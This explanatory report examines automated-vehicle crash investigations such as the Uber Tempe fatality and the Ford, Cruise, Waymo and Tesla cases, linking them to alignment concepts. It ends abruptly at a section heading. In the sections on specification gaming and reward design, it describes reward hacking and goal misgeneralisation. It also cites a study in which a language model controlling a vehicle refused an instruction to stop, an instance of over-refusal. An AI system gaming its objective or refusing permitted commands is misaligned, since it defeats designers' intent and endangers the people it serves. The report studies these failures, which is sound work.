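# What automated-driving crash investigations show about the gap between designer intent and system behaviour

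## How automated vehicles decide to brake, and who investigates when they crash

Automated driving is the use of sensors and software to steer, accelerate and brake a road vehicle. The term covers products ranging from cars that keep their lane on a highway while the owner watches to taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. US agencies have investigated crashes involving such vehicles and in some cases found no broken part. In 2018, a test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, an outcome its engineers did not want, although the software ran as they had built it. The automated driving system had logged no sensor or system failure during the trip.

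Explaining a crash like that means going through the calculations that lie between a sensor reading and the brakes.

### From sensor to brake

A car doing 45 mph covers about 20 metres a second, so if a cyclist rolls out of a side street 80 metres ahead, the car has about four seconds to detect the cyclist, predict where they are going, and stop. Developers have traditionally split this job into steps, each of which feeds the next. After the Tempe crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined one system built this way. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the test system that the ride-hailing company Uber was running there, down to individual parameter values.

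The decision to brake starts with data from the sensors. Cameras record colour and texture, so they can pick up signs and traffic lights, but they need light and measure distance poorly. Lidar measures the distance to points on surrounding surfaces by timing the return of laser pulses. Radar does the same with radio waves. It works well in darkness and also measures speed, but it gives only coarse outlines. Uber's vehicle carried eleven cameras, eight radars and one lidar unit on the roof. The lidar reached just over 100 metres in every direction. The radar reached 180 metres, but only within a 20-degree field of view at that range. Engineers write most of the signal processing at this stage by hand.

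Next the software has to detect objects in the readings, such as a clump of lidar points that stands clear of the road or a patch of pixels that belongs together. Developers usually train a neural network to do this, particularly for camera images. The network gives each candidate object a score, and engineers adjust the cut-off at which a candidate counts until the results look acceptable. A low cut-off makes the car react to steam and shadows, while a high one makes it miss cyclists. The sensors may also disagree, so the software needs a rule for combining their readings (known as fusion). Uber used a priority scheme that favoured some sensors over others and recent observations over older ones, the sort of rule engineers normally write themselves.

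Classification gives the object a label. In a typical system, this step relies most on machine learning. Developers show a neural network a very large number of labelled examples and adjust its weights until its labels match theirs. People choose the list of possible labels. Uber's list had vehicle, pedestrian and bicyclist, plus "other" for anything unknown.

A single sighting of a cyclist gives only a position. To calculate speed and heading, the software must link that sighting to earlier ones, which is called tracking. The stored past positions are the object's tracking history. Traditionally, engineers write the tracking filters by hand and tune how much weight each new measurement gets relative to the previous estimate. They also write the rules for when the software starts and discards a track.

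The car then predicts the cyclist's path, because it has to avoid where the cyclist will be. Uber's software generated several possible paths for each object, using its tracking history and a "goal" based on its type and location. A vehicle in a travel lane, for instance, generally got the goal of continuing along that lane. The predictions therefore relied partly on a learned label and an assumption about how objects with that label behave. Other developers use machine learning for more of this step. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* and judged complex machine-learning methods the most promising way to predict how road users will respond to one another.

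If an object's predicted path crosses the car's own, the motion planner has to find a new path or speed. Uber's vehicle began each trip with a premapped route as its plan, and the software revised the plan as objects appeared. Classical planners search many candidate paths and pick the one with the lowest score on a formula that adds up factors such as closeness to obstacles, delay and discomfort. Engineers write the formula and tune the weight on each term. A planner that puts a heavy weight on comfort will brake later than one that does not, even when the sensors detect the same things.

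The braking command comes last, and it depends on some of the most consequential tuned numbers in the chain. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 g, although the vehicle could reach 1 g on an ideal surface. It also capped jerk, the rate at which braking force builds up, at 5 metres per second cubed. In the cyclist example, a car travelling at 45 mph would need about 29 metres to stop if it braked at the full 7 metres per second squared at once. With the jerk cap, full braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up, and the stopping distance grows to about 42 metres. The car covers the remaining 38 metres of the original 80 in slightly less than two seconds, which is all the time available for the earlier steps.

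Engineers choose limits like these partly because unnecessary braking is also dangerous. A car that brakes hard on a highway because of a shadow may get hit from behind. An unnecessary warning does little harm, so the system can issue one on weaker evidence. In the Ford vehicles that the NTSB examined for its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), radar alone could trigger a collision warning for a moving object, but automatic braking needed high confidence from the radar and the camera combined.

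This description of separate steps is becoming outdated. Fernández Llorca and colleagues reported in 2024 that "end-to-end" deep learning was becoming the predominant approach to planning. In the fullest version, developers train one network to go from sensor input to a driving path, often by having it imitate recorded human driving. The hand-written goal and the separately tuned comfort weight may then disappear, and whatever replaces them is somewhere in the network's learned parameters. For the Tempe crash, the NTSB could tabulate the object's label and predicted path at intervals of a second or less. An end-to-end network need not produce either value, so investigators may not have that record.

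### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels, and the line that matters most runs between Level 2 and Level 3.

In Level 2, or partial, automation, the system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must constantly supervise it, notice hazards and take over when the automation fails. Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed and slows for vehicles ahead. On certain mapped highways, drivers may take their hands off the wheel while a camera on the steering column checks where they are looking. Letting go does not change their legal or practical responsibilities. According to the owner's manual, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes hard when a collision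 looks imminent, is a separate function in the same car, and a driver can switch it off and still use BlueCruise.

Systems at Level 3 and above are usually called automated driving systems (ADS). An ADS performs the whole driving task within set conditions, such as a mapped area or a maximum speed. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over, while at Levels 4 and 5 any people in the car are passengers and the system monitors the road.

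A test vehicle can have an ADS and still need a human to supervise it. Uber's system counts as an ADS because it did all the driving on its mapped routes, including lane changes, turns and traffic lights. But it was unfinished, and Uber paid an operator to sit behind the wheel, monitor the road, and keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. The operator had much the same duty as a BlueCruise driver.

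### The public record

Two federal agencies produce most of what outsiders know about these crashes, and they have different powers.

Congress directed the NTSB to determine the "probable cause" of accidents, and the agency does not assign fault or liability. Its regulations describe its investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no formal issues and no adverse parties", and federal law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Because it has no regulatory power, it can only make recommendations and keep pressing the recipients to act. After the Ford crashes, it addressed new recommendations to Ford and to two arms of the federal government.

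The NTSB is also selective about what it investigates. According to its *The Investigative Process*, the agency looks into about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year and about 60 in rail, road, marine and pipeline transport combined. As of April 2026, NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed four cases, two of them still open. The agency may make companies "parties" to an investigation, which means that they supply technical expertise and, often, the data. Uber gave investigators the recorded sensor data and a playback of the moments before the Tempe crash. This arrangement helps investigators understand proprietary software that they could hardly interpret alone, but they depend on what the company recorded.

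NTSB's *Highway Accident* describes the documents that a crash investigation produces. A preliminary report with the first facts appears within several weeks. The final report, with analysis, findings and probable cause, usually takes 12 to 24 months, though the Ford report took 25. For some crashes, the NTSB issues a short "brief" instead of a final report. The docket contains the factual records that the investigators worked from.

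The probable-cause statement, which newspapers quote, is a poor guide to the software. In Tempe and in both Ford crashes, the NTSB put an inattentive human first and listed the failings of the company or the automation as contributing factors. Readers have to turn to the factual chapters to learn how the system behaved.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the regulator. Its question is whether a vehicle has a safety defect, meaning one that creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in a crash. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) describes how a case moves along:

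- **Preliminary evaluation.** This is normally the first formal stage. Investigators publish a short opening document and send the manufacturer a letter demanding technical information.
- **Engineering analysis.** If questions remain, NHTSA moves the case up to this stage, where it may run its own tests and ask rival manufacturers for comparable data.
- **Recall.** A manufacturer must file a defect notice, the Part 573 report, within five working days of when it knew or should have known of a safety defect. The notice describes the defect, the vehicles affected and the remedy. NHTSA can order a recall but rarely needs to. In 2019 it processed 966 recalls and opened only 37 new investigations.
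- **Recall query.** NHTSA opens one to check whether the manufacturer carried out a recall properly, including whether the remedy was adequate.

NHTSA aims to finish a preliminary evaluation or a recall query within eight months and an engineering analysis within 18, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. It posts the main documents online after removing confidential business information, so a reader may find NHTSA's question to a company but not the company's answer.

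Two current cases show these stages. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of BlueCruise in April 2024, after two fatal collisions with stationary vehicles, and later raised it to an engineering analysis. By the time it wrote its *Information Request ID EA25001-01*, the agency knew of four frontal collisions. In October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, after a driverless Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus while students were getting off. Because Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, the agency reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before. Waymo filed a recall that December for 3,067 vehicles. No car went back to a garage. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that the company had finished updating the software on all of them three weeks earlier. In November 2026 NHTSA opened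 a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the 2025 fix worked, as reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Companies sometimes commission their own crash reports. Cruise, the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, hired outside lawyers and engineers to examine a 2023 crash in San Francisco and published their findings. Such a report can draw on internal messages and engineering data that no agency has released. But the company picks the investigators and sets their terms, so it makes sense to check the report against regulators' files where they overlap. The Cruise report is more important because the crash is not among the NTSB's four cases.

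These are the cases with the most to offer on the gap between what designers wanted and what their systems did:

- In Tempe in March 2018, an Uber test vehicle under automated control struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road.
- In San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, a Ford in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at about 75 mph and killed its driver.
- In Philadelphia in March 2024, another Ford in the same mode ran into two stationary cars at about 72 mph and killed both drivers.
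- In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath.
- In Austin, Texas, in the 2025–26 school year, Waymo vehicles drove past school buses that had stopped for children.

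## Intent, specification, trained objective and threshold

Designers of a car that brakes by itself want it to avoid hitting people and to avoid braking unnecessarily. To build it, engineers write requirements, train networks and set thresholds. Each of these steps can fail to capture part of what the designers intended, even if nobody makes a mistake that a code review would catch.

### How a wish becomes a number

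*Designer intent* is what the people who built the system want it to do, including what they never wrote down. An engineer who wants the car not to hit people also means people who are in wheelchairs, in costume or lying in the road, but has probably never listed these cases.

The *specification* is the written attempt to express that intent in requirements, rules and parameter values. It might require the car to detect pedestrians 80 metres ahead and brake for any whose predicted path crosses its own. Somebody then has to define "pedestrian", and a definition based on upright, walking figures leaves out a person lying in the road. "Do not brake for nothing" is even harder to write down, and may end up as a limit of one unnecessary hard stop per 10,000 km. *Safe AI* (2022) calls this difference between intended and specified functionality a "semantic gap". It arises partly because traffic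 is unpredictable, and partly because engineers are handing the car decisions that used to rest on human intuition or ethical judgement, which nobody knows how to specify. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that designers write an objective with particular situations in mind, so the written version is only evidence of what they want.

The *trained objective* is the quantity that developers optimise a learned component for. For an object detector, this is usually some measure of agreement with human labels, which is a measurable proxy for what developers care about. If 100 of the 10,000 labelled objects in a test set are people, a network that never outputs "person" can get 99% of the labels right while missing every person. Developers give rare classes more weight to counter this, but they have to choose how much. Plain accuracy also counts a person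 missed at 10 metres the same as a person missed at 100.

The *threshold* is the score above which the system acts. Suppose the network's score p is the true probability that there is a person ahead. Let M be the harm from a miss (failing to brake for a person) and F the harm from a false alarm (braking for nothing). The expected harm is (1 − p)F from braking and pM from not braking, so the car should brake when p is above F/(F + M). A threshold of 0.5 treats the two errors as equally bad. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be about 0.001.

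A car checking the road ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one in 10,000 checks of an empty road gives a score above 0.001, the car brakes hard three or four times an hour. So engineers raise the threshold, require several detections in a row, or make the car wait before braking, all of which reduce false alarms but make misses more likely. Uber's engineers made the car wait one second, which they called action suppression.

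### Faults, limits and learned mistakes

The code already matches the specification in the cases that matter here. A car can also hit someone because of a hardware fault, such as a dead lidar unit, or a coding bug, such as reading distances in feet when the specification gives them in metres. Making the code match the specification fixes such a bug.

Sometimes the car cannot do what everyone wanted. Fog may hide a person from every sensor until it is too late to stop, and rewriting the requirements will not help. A learned component can also become incompetent when its inputs differ from its training data, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls capability misgeneralisation. Better predictions would help an incompetent system, but they could make matters worse in a system with the wrong aim, because it would pursue that aim more effectively.

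Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means satisfying an objective as written while defeating its purpose. A driving program scored only on avoiding collisions and unnecessary braking could get a perfect score by staying parked. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the score from loopholes in the training environment, but notes that the boundary is fuzzy. The parked car exploits a flawed score, so developers would have to change what they reward. If simulated pedestrians vanished whenever the car sounded its horn, a program might learn to drive through crowds by honking, and developers would have to fix the simulator.

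In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns the wrong goal even though its training objective can be correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that competently pursues an undesired goal that happened to produce good results in training. In the standard example, repeated in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a video-game agent is rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training, reaching the end of the level coincides with getting the coin, so the agent learns to go to the end and keeps doing so when the coin is elsewhere. A braking network could fail in the same way if everyone in its training footage crossed at marked crossings. It might learn to slow for crossings, get excellent scores, and then hit someone crossing mid-block.

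Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation both require a learning process that produces the unwanted behaviour, so neither term fits a delay or cut-off that an engineer set by hand.

### The car industry's own term

Road-vehicle engineers have separate terms for a car that is dangerous even though nothing in it is broken. The older standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions and assumes that the car would be safe if everything worked as intended. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), drops that assumption.

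The central term in ISO 21448 is *functional insufficiency*, which covers insufficiencies of specification and performance insufficiencies. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour, such as an incomplete rule for adaptive cruise control that lets the car follow too closely. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation that contributes to hazardous behaviour, such as a sensor with too short a range. Either may stay hidden until some feature of the situation, called a "triggering condition", exposes it. ISO's example of a false alarm is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway.

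For the braking example, the two vocabularies line up roughly like this:

| What went wrong | Alignment term | Road-vehicle term |
|---|---|---|
| The lidar unit dies | None | Fault (ISO 26262) |
| The code reads metres as feet | None | Fault (ISO 26262) |
| Fog hides the person | Limit of ability | Performance insufficiency |
| "Pedestrian" leaves out people lying down | Misspecification | Insufficiency of specification |
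| The brake threshold is too high | No settled term | Insufficiency of specification, if the requirements set the number |
| The car learned to slow for crossings, not people | Goal misgeneralisation | Probably performance insufficiency |
| The car stays parked to keep a perfect score | Specification gaming | None, since nobody is in danger |

The two fields overlap heavily but measure behaviour against different benchmarks. Alignment researchers compare it with what the designers wanted. ISO defines "intended functionality" as "specified functionality", which leaves no term for what the designers wanted but didn't write down. Under ISO's approach, the question is whether the remaining risk is unreasonable by society's standards, regardless of what the designers wanted.

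Goal misgeneralisation fits worst, because a performance insufficiency is by definition a limitation of technical capability, and a network that slows smoothly for every crossing does not lack capability. More capability might only make the network better at spotting crossings.

*Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that ISO 21448 has general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for dealing with specification insufficiencies. ISS, Serbia's standards body, listed a second edition of the standard as a working draft in July 2026.

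ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, does define value alignment. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, quote the definition, which requires behaviour "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system". They add that the document has only a few short sections on the subject. They also tested four language models that turned spoken commands into vehicle controls. One model refused an instruction to stop, which they linked to over-refusal, the tendency of chatbots to turn down harmless requests.

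### A score that accepts a crash every 110 metres

Reinforcement learning makes the trained objective unusually easy to inspect. Developers let a program try actions, often in a simulator, and adjust it towards whatever earns the highest total score. A formula called the reward function computes the score, so anyone can check what it rewards without training the program. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examines the reward functions in 19 published papers. Knox, Allievi and colleagues studied ten of them closely, asking the papers' authors for missing details.

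"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" proposes eight sanity checks for reward functions, the formulas that score a program's driving. Four look for outright flaws: rewards for a driving style instead of an outcome (reward shaping without safeguards), rankings of two trips that differ from people's, too much tolerance of risk, and loopholes that a program could learn. The other four look for warning signs: a missing consideration such as passenger comfort, an outcome counted twice, weights tuned by trial and error, and too little published detail for anyone to check the design.

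In at least 13 of the 19 papers, the reward formula scored driving style. One formula penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. That may explain why the review found no spectacular loopholes, since a team that saw its car driving in circles would have changed the formula. But correcting behaviour seen in tests does little to ensure that the car will behave well in situations the tests didn't cover.

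The preference check compares a parked car with one that drives well for half its route and then crashes. Nine of the reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of them scored the crash higher. The formula published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, added one point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for a total wreck. Knox and colleagues calculated that, on a 1 km route, crashing halfway earned 501 points and staying parked earned none.

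The remaining two formulas scored the crash below the parked car, which makes it possible to work out how much risk they would accept. One was for crossing an intersection. It deducted 0.01 points for every 0.2-second step and 10 points for a collision, and paid 1 point for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed a 20-metre crossing that takes four seconds, with a time limit of 20 seconds:

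- Crossing safely takes 20 steps and earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- Crashing halfway takes 10 steps and earns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1.
- Waiting until time runs out takes 100 steps and earns −1.

Let p be the probability of crossing safely. Driving and waiting score the same when 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1, so p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. A car with a slightly higher p scores more by driving than by waiting, even though it crashes on about one attempt in six. It makes about 5.06 safe crossings for every crash, plus half a crossing before the crash, so it travels about 5.56 crossings of 20 metres, or roughly 110 metres, per collision.

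The most cautious of the nine formulas gave about 1 km per collision, which is 2,000 times the crash rate Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

These numbers measure how little weight a formula gives safety when safety competes with something else. They don't predict how a trained car would drive, because under the intersection formula a car that crashes less still scores better. They also come from research papers, one of them about a racing game, and not from cars on sale. The intersection formula would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 points, instead of 10, to match even the drunk teenagers' rate of roughly one collision per 2,000 km.

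Researchers have a practical reason not to do that. A program that is just starting to learn crashes constantly, and if the penalty is huge, it may learn that the best policy is never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that developers can start with a program that already drives competently, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still found sparse or poorly shaped rewards to be a "pervasive limitation". A common complaint is that researchers add all the objectives into a single number, so enough comfort or speed can outweigh a collision. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) rank the objectives instead. They found that under a strict ranking the car may stand still to gain negligible clearance, so they gave each objective a tolerance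 and ignored differences smaller than it. Their method reduced collisions in the CARLA simulator, but each tolerance is a threshold that somebody has to choose.

Proxies are also hard to eliminate. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives a procedure for going from a task description to measurable quantities and then to weights. Its driving example uses peak acceleration or jerk as a proxy for collisions. A car that bumps into a pedestrian at walking pace may produce little of either, while an emergency stop that saves someone produces a lot. Shi and Knox do warn about proxies that a program can game, and recommend using several that it could not game all at once.

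Other researchers have turned the preference check into a tool. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a measure of how closely a reward function's ranking of trips matches a person's. In a study with 11 people, those who had the measure were more likely to pick a reward function that led to better behaviour. Designing a reward function from scratch still took a lot of work. Participants in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) went through 40 rounds of revision even with the measure.

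### The rolling stop

In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because a feature that worked as designed let them roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. The feature was part of Full Self-Driving (Beta), a driver-assistance package. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for a rolling stop. The owner had to have the feature switched on, the car had to be approaching an all-way stop below 5.6 mph, and every road into the intersection needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Visibility had to be sufficient, and the software had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop.

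Tesla had released the feature in October 2020. It met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided on the recall the day after the second meeting. The company knew of no crashes, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). But rolling through a stop sign is illegal in most states, according to Motor Authority, and Tesla told owners in its *Important Safety Recall* letter that it "has decided that a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety exists".

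Tesla's designers intended a rolling stop, specified one, and set thresholds that produced one. That behaviour conflicted with the law, so the word "defect" in a recall notice does not establish that a system departed from its designers' intent. "It worked as designed" is therefore also a poor defence. The ISO approach fits this case more easily, since a specified behaviour can still carry an unreasonable risk.

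The feature itself may have contained a smaller mismatch. Tesla presumably wanted its cars to roll only when nobody was there, but the written condition was that the software had *detected* nobody. A full stop gives the car and the driver more time to detect someone the sensors missed.

A year later Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with the same package, and "not coming to a complete stop" was again among the examples (Fortune, 2023). Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* refers to manoeuvres that could infringe "local traffic laws or customs" and lists the cause as not reported, so this time an outsider cannot tell from the document whether engineers programmed the behaviour or the software learned it from human drivers.

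### Changing one layer at a time

Crashes where the outcome departed from intent can be sorted by which layer, if changed alone, would have changed the outcome.

Suppose a car with a brake threshold of 0.5 hits a person. If the detector's score stayed at 0.3 for the two seconds before the crash, a threshold of 0.2 would have stopped the car, so the threshold is at fault. If the score never rose above 0.0001, no usable threshold would have helped, and the fault probably lies in the trained objective and the training examples. If the score was 0.95 but a rule told the car to brake only for people already in its lane, the specification is at fault. Reliance on a human supervisor is also part of the specification, because engineers included that person in the design. If the designers would change nothing after seeing the crash, their intent is at fault.

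Sometimes no layer passes the test, as when the lidar has failed, the code has a bug, or a person steps out five metres ahead of a car travelling at 45 mph. When several layers pass, it is more accurate to name them all than to choose one.

Even if changing a layer would have prevented the crash, that layer is not necessarily the one to fix. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would have saved this person, but it might make every car in the fleet brake for shadows. A better detector could reduce both missed detections of people and needless braking, but it would take more work.

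The best way to apply the test is to rerun the software on the recorded sensor data with one thing changed, but usually only the company can do that. Outside investigators have to reason from logged scores, labels and timings. In a fully end-to-end network there may be no separate braking threshold to change, which leaves the training objective and the data as the main candidates.

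## Changing labels and lost tracking history in the Tempe crash

Uber's test vehicle detected Elaine Herzberg from about 107 metres away, 5.6 seconds before hitting her, and tracked her until the impact. In that time its software labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never a pedestrian. It did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

The crash happened just before 10 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, on North Mill Avenue in Tempe. Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across the northbound side of the road. She had started from the median and was moving from left to right as seen from the car. She had to cross two left-turn lanes that were just beginning to form, then the left through lane, then the right through lane, where the car was travelling at about 45 mph. The nearest crosswalk was 116 metres up the road.

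### How the software predicted a path

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its goal, such as continuing along a travel lane, and its tracking history. When the label changed, the software stopped using that history, so it treated an object relabelled from "vehicle" to "bicycle" as new. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", predicted that they would stay where they were, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it might still predict from their measured velocity that they would cross if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

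The NTSB reconstructed the effect of these rules from Uber's recorded data:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Alternating between standing still and the left through lane |
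| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path |

The radar estimated Herzberg's speed 5.6 seconds before impact. When the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object, so it did not carry over the radar's estimate and could not determine her velocity. For the next second it classified her as "other" and therefore assumed she was not moving.

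At 4.2 seconds before impact, the software reclassified Herzberg as a vehicle, again with no tracking history. That label lasted long enough for the software to collect a few positions, and at 3.9 seconds it predicted that she would continue along the left through lane, alongside the car. She had just entered that lane and was walking across it. Over the next second or so, the label kept switching between "vehicle" and "other". After each switch the software treated her as stationary, and whenever a label persisted it again predicted that she would travel along the left through lane. The software had no reason to brake under either prediction.

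The bicycle label at 2.6 seconds before impact led to the same pair of predictions. At 1.5 seconds, the software again classified Herzberg as "other", and she was partly in the car's lane. Because the software treated her as stationary, it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked. The software now classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, and it began the one-second suppression of braking.

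The table does not fully explain the software's behaviour. When the software newly classified the object as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, it treated the object as motionless, but when it did so again at 1.2 seconds, it immediately predicted a path along the lane. The NTSB notes that the predictions depended on many factors besides those it listed.

### What her past positions pointed to

The simplest way to predict where someone will walk is to assume they will keep the same speed and direction. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2019) calls this "a simple but effective prediction method". It needs two recent positions and no label.

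The following sketch applies the method to Herzberg. It is illustrative, because it uses rounded positions and lane widths from the NTSB report and assumes that she walked straight across. Distances are measured from the edge of the median:

- At 5.6 seconds before impact, she was about 3.0 metres out.
- At 3.9 seconds, she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 6.0 metres out. She had covered 3.0 metres in 1.7 seconds, or about 1.76 metres per second.
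- The car was then 74 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 44.8 mph, so it would get there in about 3.7 seconds.
- In 3.7 seconds she would walk another 6.5 metres and be 12.5 metres out.
- The car's lane ran from about 10.2 to 14.3 metres out.

So a prediction made 3.9 seconds before impact puts her near the middle of the car's lane just as the car arrives. It also has her reaching the edge of that lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, when the recorded data first place her partly in the car's path. If the first position is wrong by half a metre in either direction, the prediction still puts her between 11.4 and 13.6 metres out, inside the lane. The 74 metres available was more than enough for the car to stop, since it needed about 42 metres from 45 mph within Uber's braking limits.

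There is good reason to give objects goals as well, because assuming constant velocity works poorly in other situations. Someone walking towards the kerb usually stops there, and a car that assumed they would keep walking would brake for many people who were about to wait. But Herzberg was already in the road, and the goals the software gave her were to travel along it.

### The crosswalk explanation

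IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explained the crash differently, reporting that the system could not classify anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. If that were true, the mistake would have been in the labelling rules, and the system could never have labelled Herzberg correctly where she was.

The account has a basis in the official record. In its factual chapter, the NTSB writes that the system never classified her as a pedestrian "because she was crossing N. Mill Avenue at a location without a crosswalk". In its analysis chapter, however, it describes a limit on goals rather than labels, writing that the system "could detect and identify pedestrians" but would not give them a goal of jaywalking.

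The second version fits the rest of the record better. The software could predict a midblock crossing for someone it continually labelled a pedestrian, and that rule would be pointless if the software could not label anyone a pedestrian midblock. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier factual document from the docket, suggests how the two claims became mixed up. Its version of the sentence says that the system neither classified her as a pedestrian nor correctly predicted her goal "as a jaywalking pedestrian or a cyclist", and gives the missing crosswalk as the reason for both failures. The missing crosswalk plausibly explains the wrong goal, but not the wrong label.

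Templeton (2019), in *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality*, corrected the crosswalk story, which he had also reported earlier. He thought the software probably failed to label Herzberg a pedestrian because she was walking a bicycle. He also argued that the missing crossing goal played no role in the crash, and that "the real technical error" was that the software lost the record of her past movement.

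He is right that a crossing goal for pedestrians would not have helped, because the software never labelled the object a pedestrian. But the bicycle label lasted from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the longest stretch without a change before the software recognised an emergency. That gave the software about a second to build up a history of sideways movement, yet the table shows no change in its prediction that the bicycle would follow the left through lane. Either the history was still too short to have much effect, or the software gave more weight to the lane-following goal. The NTSB does not say how much weight it gave to each. A crossing goal for bicycles might therefore have helped.

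Uber knew that people crossed midblock. Its test vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while testing. Uber had trained the operators to look out for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course. The company also wanted its cars to avoid jaywalkers, but it left them out of the goals it wrote for the software.

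### Perception errors and a design choice

Changing one part of the system at a time helps to separate the causes.

If the software had consistently labelled Herzberg a pedestrian from the first lidar detection, its existing rules would have allowed it to predict a crossing from her velocity, so better perception could have prevented the crash. Changing only the history rule would have given the software a record of her sideways movement by 3.9 seconds before impact, despite the wrong labels. That would probably have helped, but the bicycle episode and the separate rule that "other" objects stand still make it uncertain. Adding only a crossing goal for pedestrians would have made no difference.

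The wrong labels came from the perception system, a component that usually relies on machine learning. The NTSB does not explain how Uber built its classifier or why it failed here. In its table, the NTSB attributes every label to radar or lidar, and Templeton asked what the cameras had contributed, since they should be better at recognising a person with a bicycle. Herzberg becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact.

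Discarding the history was a design choice. The NTSB describes it that way, and nothing in the record suggests that the software learned it from data. The rule made the whole system depend on labels being stable as well as accurate. Suppose a classifier takes ten readings a second, labels 90% of them correctly, and makes its errors independently. It will get ten readings in a row right only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Such a classifier might score well on a test that counted correct labels, but under Uber's rule it would usually fail to provide a full second of uninterrupted history.

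The record gives no reason for the rule. The engineers may have worried about mixing up objects. When a person walks past a parked car, a tracker can jump from one to the other, so a change of label may mean that the stored positions belong to the wrong object, in which case it makes sense to discard them. But the engineers still had to choose what the software should assume about an object with no history, and it is dangerous to assume that something in the middle of a road will stay where it is. Cruise's engineers chose differently for objects close to a collision. Their robotaxi also stopped consistently classifying the pedestrian as a pedestrian in the 2023 San Francisco crash, but they had programmed it to assume that unclassified "occupied space" was a pedestrian, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

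In ISO 21448 terms, the unstable labels were a performance insufficiency and the history rule was an insufficiency of specification. A person pushing a bicycle across the road midblock was the triggering condition that exposed both. The NTSB made a similar criticism. It accepted that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system, but faulted Uber for failing to manage the resulting risk.

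### The repair and Uber's simulation

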